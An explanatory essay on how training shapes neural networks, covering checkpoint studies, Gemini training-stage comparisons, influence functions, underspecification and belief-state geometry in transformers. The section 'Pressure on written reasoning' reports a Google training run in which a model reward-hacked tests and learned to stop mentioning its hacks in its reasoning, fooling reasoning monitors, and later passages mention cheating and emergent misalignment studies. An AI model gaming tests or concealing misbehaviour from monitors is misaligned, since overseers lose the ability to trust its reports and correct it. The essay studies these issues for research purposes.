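A training program can save a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, every few hundred steps. Researchers then measure a behaviour and an internal property of the network at every checkpoint and compare how the two change. Nanda and colleagues did this with their modular-addition network and found that the clocks formed long before the answers improved.

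The order in which structures and behaviours appear during training can rule out some explanations. A structure that appears after a behaviour can't be its original cause, but one that appears earlier might still be a by-product. To find a cause, researchers have to change something about the training and compare the results.

Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team did this with whole stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Finally, they have it attempt tasks and train it to make highly scored attempts more likely (reinforcement learning). The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the production models.

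The two kinds of model behaved more alike than the team had expected. They scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, on refusing harmful requests and on a programming task with an incentive to cheat, and they responded similarly to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The team concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but warned that this may not be true of other models or future versions of Gemini. Developers can use the result to decide which stage to work on, but not to identify which fine-tuning examples mattered.

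### Pressure on written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can still change a model's behaviour a great deal when the scoring consistently favours particular behaviour. One risk is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. If the scoring also covers the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its hacks.

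Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Yet words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

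If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less explicitly about the hacks it still mentioned.

For example, suppose a hack earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a hack loses 0.5. A hack the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training that favours high scores will therefore favour unmentioned hacks if the model ever tries them.

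In a similar run for comparison, Google hid the reasoning from the scoring, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacks, and finding it did not require a map of the model's circuits. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26 per cent rise in hacking, which might have happened without the penalty.

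The training history doesn't show what goes on inside the model during a silent hack, so we can't use it to work out what a monitor should look for once the written reasoning stops being informative. It also doesn't show whether the model would hide other kinds of misbehaviour, or how much the result would vary if Google repeated the run.

Developers can act on the result anyway. Google's policy, which the commentator Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is not to train against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. Zvi suspects that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so people don't have to rely on qualitative arguments like the one about points.

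### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

The most direct way to find out whether a training example matters is to remove it and retrain the network. Nobody can do this for each of billions of examples, so researchers use influence estimates to try to calculate the result without retraining.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every number. Training it on 100 numbers with the loss ½(θ − y)² sets θ to their average, say 4. One of the numbers is 9. How much does that 9 help the model predict a new number, 10?

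The loss on the new number is ½(4 − 10)² = 18. The estimated change in this loss if we remove a training example is

(1/n) × g_new × H⁻¹ × g_old

where n is the number of training examples, g_new is the slope of the loss on the new number, g_old is its slope on the training example, and H measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. Here g_new is 4 − 10 = −6, g_old is 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, so the estimate is 30/100 = 0.3. If we actually remove the 9, the average falls to 391/99 = 3.949 and the loss rises to 18.304. The estimate is almost exactly right.

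For a language model, the "new number" is an answer that someone wants to explain, and the loss measures how low a probability the model assigned to that answer. Researchers calculate the slope for every weight, do the same for each candidate passage in the training data, and rank the passages by their estimated influence on the answer. H is now a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a billion weights it has 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a passage's estimated influence dropped almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order, which suggests that the models had learned something narrower than the fact the passage stated.

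The method has the same weakness as switching off units one at a time. If 1,000 documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a tiny score even though the model learned the fact from them. The formula also describes a small adjustment to the finished network, whereas retraining from the beginning without the example could produce a very different network, especially if the example had an effect early on. The best check is to remove a group of highly ranked examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing a random group.

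### One recipe, many networks

A recipe may not even determine what the network will do. Suppose that a network has to recognise cows and uses two features: x₁ is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for grass and −1 otherwise. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the training photographs every cow stands on grass and nothing else does, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and one that starts with −0.3 and 0.3 ends with 0.2 and 0.8.

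The two networks give the same output on every training photograph. But for a cow on a beach, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, so the first network outputs 0.6 (a cow) and the second outputs −0.6 (no cow). They had the same objective, architecture, learning rule and data.

Real networks can differ just as much. In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, and trained them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer. On familiar kinds of sentence, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But when the copies had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

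One reply is to make the recipe more specific, for example by adding the penalty on large weights that *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* discusses. In the cow example, this penalty would make both weights about 0.5 wherever they started. The networks would then agree about the cow on the beach, but their output would be 0, which is no answer. Networks from different training runs can therefore agree without having learned the right thing.

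Another reply is that a recipe predicts a range of networks, and researchers can train many copies to see which properties they share. This is practical for small networks, but a company that trains its largest model only once can't do it, and people usually want to explain that model's behaviour.

It is also hard to predict how far a trained behavior will generalize. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments in which researchers knew exactly what they had trained a model to do. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it also began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating, and it cheated on other graded tasks too, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model in situations unrelated to hacking or grading. For example,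 it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. People can now suggest reasons for the difference, but it was not obvious beforehand from the training alone.

### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

A normative account of a language model describes what a perfect predictor of the next token would have to know. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested one such account on data from hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The predictor receives only the symbols.

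In one of their examples, a process emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point should give each of the three phases a probability of 1/3. Suppose it then reads a 1.

| Phase before the symbol | Probability | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | Phase after the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emits 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Emits 1 |
| Emits 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Emits a random digit |
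| Emits a random digit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Emits 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities of the hidden states. This update is one application of Bayes' rule, and the list of probabilities is called a belief state. The next digit is random with probability 2/3 and a definite 0 with probability 1/3, so the chance that it is 0 is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3.

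Suppose the next symbol is 0. The same calculation now gives equal odds that the process is about to emit 0 or 1. The chance of a 0 is 1/2, as it was before the predictor had seen anything. But if another 0 follows, the predictor has read 1, 0, 0 and can be certain that the next symbol is 1, whereas a predictor that has read only a single 0 can give 1 a probability of only 2/3. So an ideal predictor has to remember more than it needs to predict the next symbol, because the extra information may matter later.

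### Finding beliefs in a network

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

At each position in the text, the network's last layer held 64 numbers. The researchers looked for weighted sums of these numbers that would match the three ideal probabilities. If a is the list of 64 numbers and b is the belief state, they fitted

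b ≈ Wa + c

where W is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted W and c to 20 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs, the pattern disappeared. They also repeated the test at several points in training, and found that the fractal emerged gradually and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

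In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol closely reflect the belief state, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). However, no single layer contained the whole pattern, and the researchers found it only by combining all the layers.

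The theory predicted what information the network would hold, but not that a weighted sum would be enough to read it. Someone had already built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs in this way. Gradient descent evidently favours the simpler format, and a theory of ideal prediction doesn't explain why.

### How attention updates a belief

An account of the ideal solution also leaves out how the network computes it. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, with each step depending on the one before, whereas a transformer's attention layer processes all the earlier symbols at once.

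Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the best update would look like under this restriction. An attention head can only add up separate contributions from earlier symbols. In Mess3, the process moves to each of the two other hidden states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. Evidence about the hidden state n steps ago should therefore count in proportion to

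(1 − 3x)ⁿ

When x is 0.15, the weights for one, two and three steps back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. Attention in the trained networks decreased in the same pattern.

The formula also predicts when a single attention head will fail. If x is 0.5, the process never stays in the same state, and the weights are −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. Evidence that the process was in a certain state one step ago is then evidence that it isn't there now. But attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the alternating signs. As expected, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the network reached the predicted solution.

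This result is a strong reply to the complaint that normative models ignore mechanisms, because the researchers predicted a detail of the mechanism from the ideal solution and one fact about the architecture. But the networks had only one layer, the match was best for only part of the range of settings, and they could not derive how the rest of the layer turns the rough beliefs into accurate ones.

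### Do large language models do the same?

A predictor of natural language might have to track 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions about a story. Storing a probability for every combination of answers would take 2^20 = 1,048,576 numbers. Shai and colleagues expected that a network would have to compress beliefs this large. If the questions are independent, the predictor can store just 20 probabilities without losing any information. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that beliefs about two agents that respond to each other can similarly stay separate through every update if they start out uncorrelated. Transformers trained on such interactions also developed separate representations. But facts in real text are often related, so this kind of compression would lose some information.

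In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open-weight language models. They gave each one 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The language models had to work out the rules of each process from the prompt alone. By the end of the sequences, weighted sums of their internal activity matched the ideal beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

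Balcells and colleagues then intervened on the part of the activity that represented the beliefs. Replacing it with an unrelated belief made the predictions substantially worse, while replacing it with the correct one left them about as good as before. This is better evidence than a good fit because it shows that the representation affects the output. But the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results are weaker evidence about processes that are hard for a model to predict.

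The models also fell short of the ideal. Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as an ideal predictor that looks back only three to five letters. For most models and processes, a simple decoder attached to the internal activity predicted better than the model's own output, so some of the information was apparently present in the network but lost before the output. Balcells and colleagues could measure the shortfall by comparing the models with the theory of ideal prediction, but they had to examine the layers to find where the loss occurred.

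*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that transformers' ability to track beliefs in artificial sequences doesn't show that they do so in natural language. In the most direct search so far, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for groups of features in pretrained language models that behaved like belief states, and found only one that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

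Weighted sums may also be the wrong thing to look for. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models' representations of numerical distributions can lie along curves. A straight line between two points on a curve usually leaves the curve, so pushing a model's activity straight from one belief towards another may produce a state the model never normally reaches.

### Why a network memorises or generalises

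Real networks often fail to find the ideal solution, and researchers can try to explain this by adding a penalty for complexity to a normative theory. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to predict how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. In one of the paper's three tasks, the network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It trains on a fixed collection of D urns.

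The ideal strategy depends on how one defines the task. A memorising predictor infers which of the D training urns the balls came from, while a generalising predictor allows for any possible urn and mostly counts the colours.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 20 per cent red balls and the other with 80 per cent. Someone then draws 100 balls from a new urn, and 60 are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the 80 per cent urn, so it gives the next ball an 80 per cent chance of being red. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count and gets 61/102, or about 60 per cent. The memorising predictor is better on the training urns, however.

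Wurgaft and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of the memorising and generalising strategies throughout training. Networks trained on few urns soon memorised, while those trained on many generalised. With an intermediate number, the networks first generalised and later switched to memorising, even though generalising had never been the best strategy for the urns they were trained on.

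The explanation is that memorising costs more, because the network has to store every urn. In a simplified version of the theory, a network's preference for memorising is

t × ΔL − ΔK

where t is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data and ΔK is how much more complex it is. Early on, the cost dominates and the network generalises. If ΔL is 0.02 and ΔK is 100, the switch comes when t reaches 5,000. Doubling the number of urns might double ΔK to 200 and halve ΔL to 0.01, since a larger collection of urns covers more of the possibilities and leaves less to gain from knowing them. The switch would then come at 20,000, four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the delay grows faster than the number of urns.

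The full theory has only three adjustable parameters, and it also predicted the networks' behaviour under conditions that the researchers had not used to fit those parameters. Both facts weaken the objection, which Bowers and Davis raised about models of the mind, that adding a penalty can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The theory made its predictions without using the networks' weights.

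For the same reason, it doesn't show how a network stores the urns or counts the colours. It also requires researchers to write down the competing strategies in advance, which is easy for the urn task but not for a language model trained on much of the internet.

Once a model has been through reinforcement learning, predicting text is no longer its whole objective, and the objective developers use may differ from the one they intend. In the example with points, honest work is the best solution to the task the developers had in mind, but hacking silently scores highest. A normative model of Google's training run might have predicted the wrong behaviour unless the normative model's objective had included the pressure on written reasoning.
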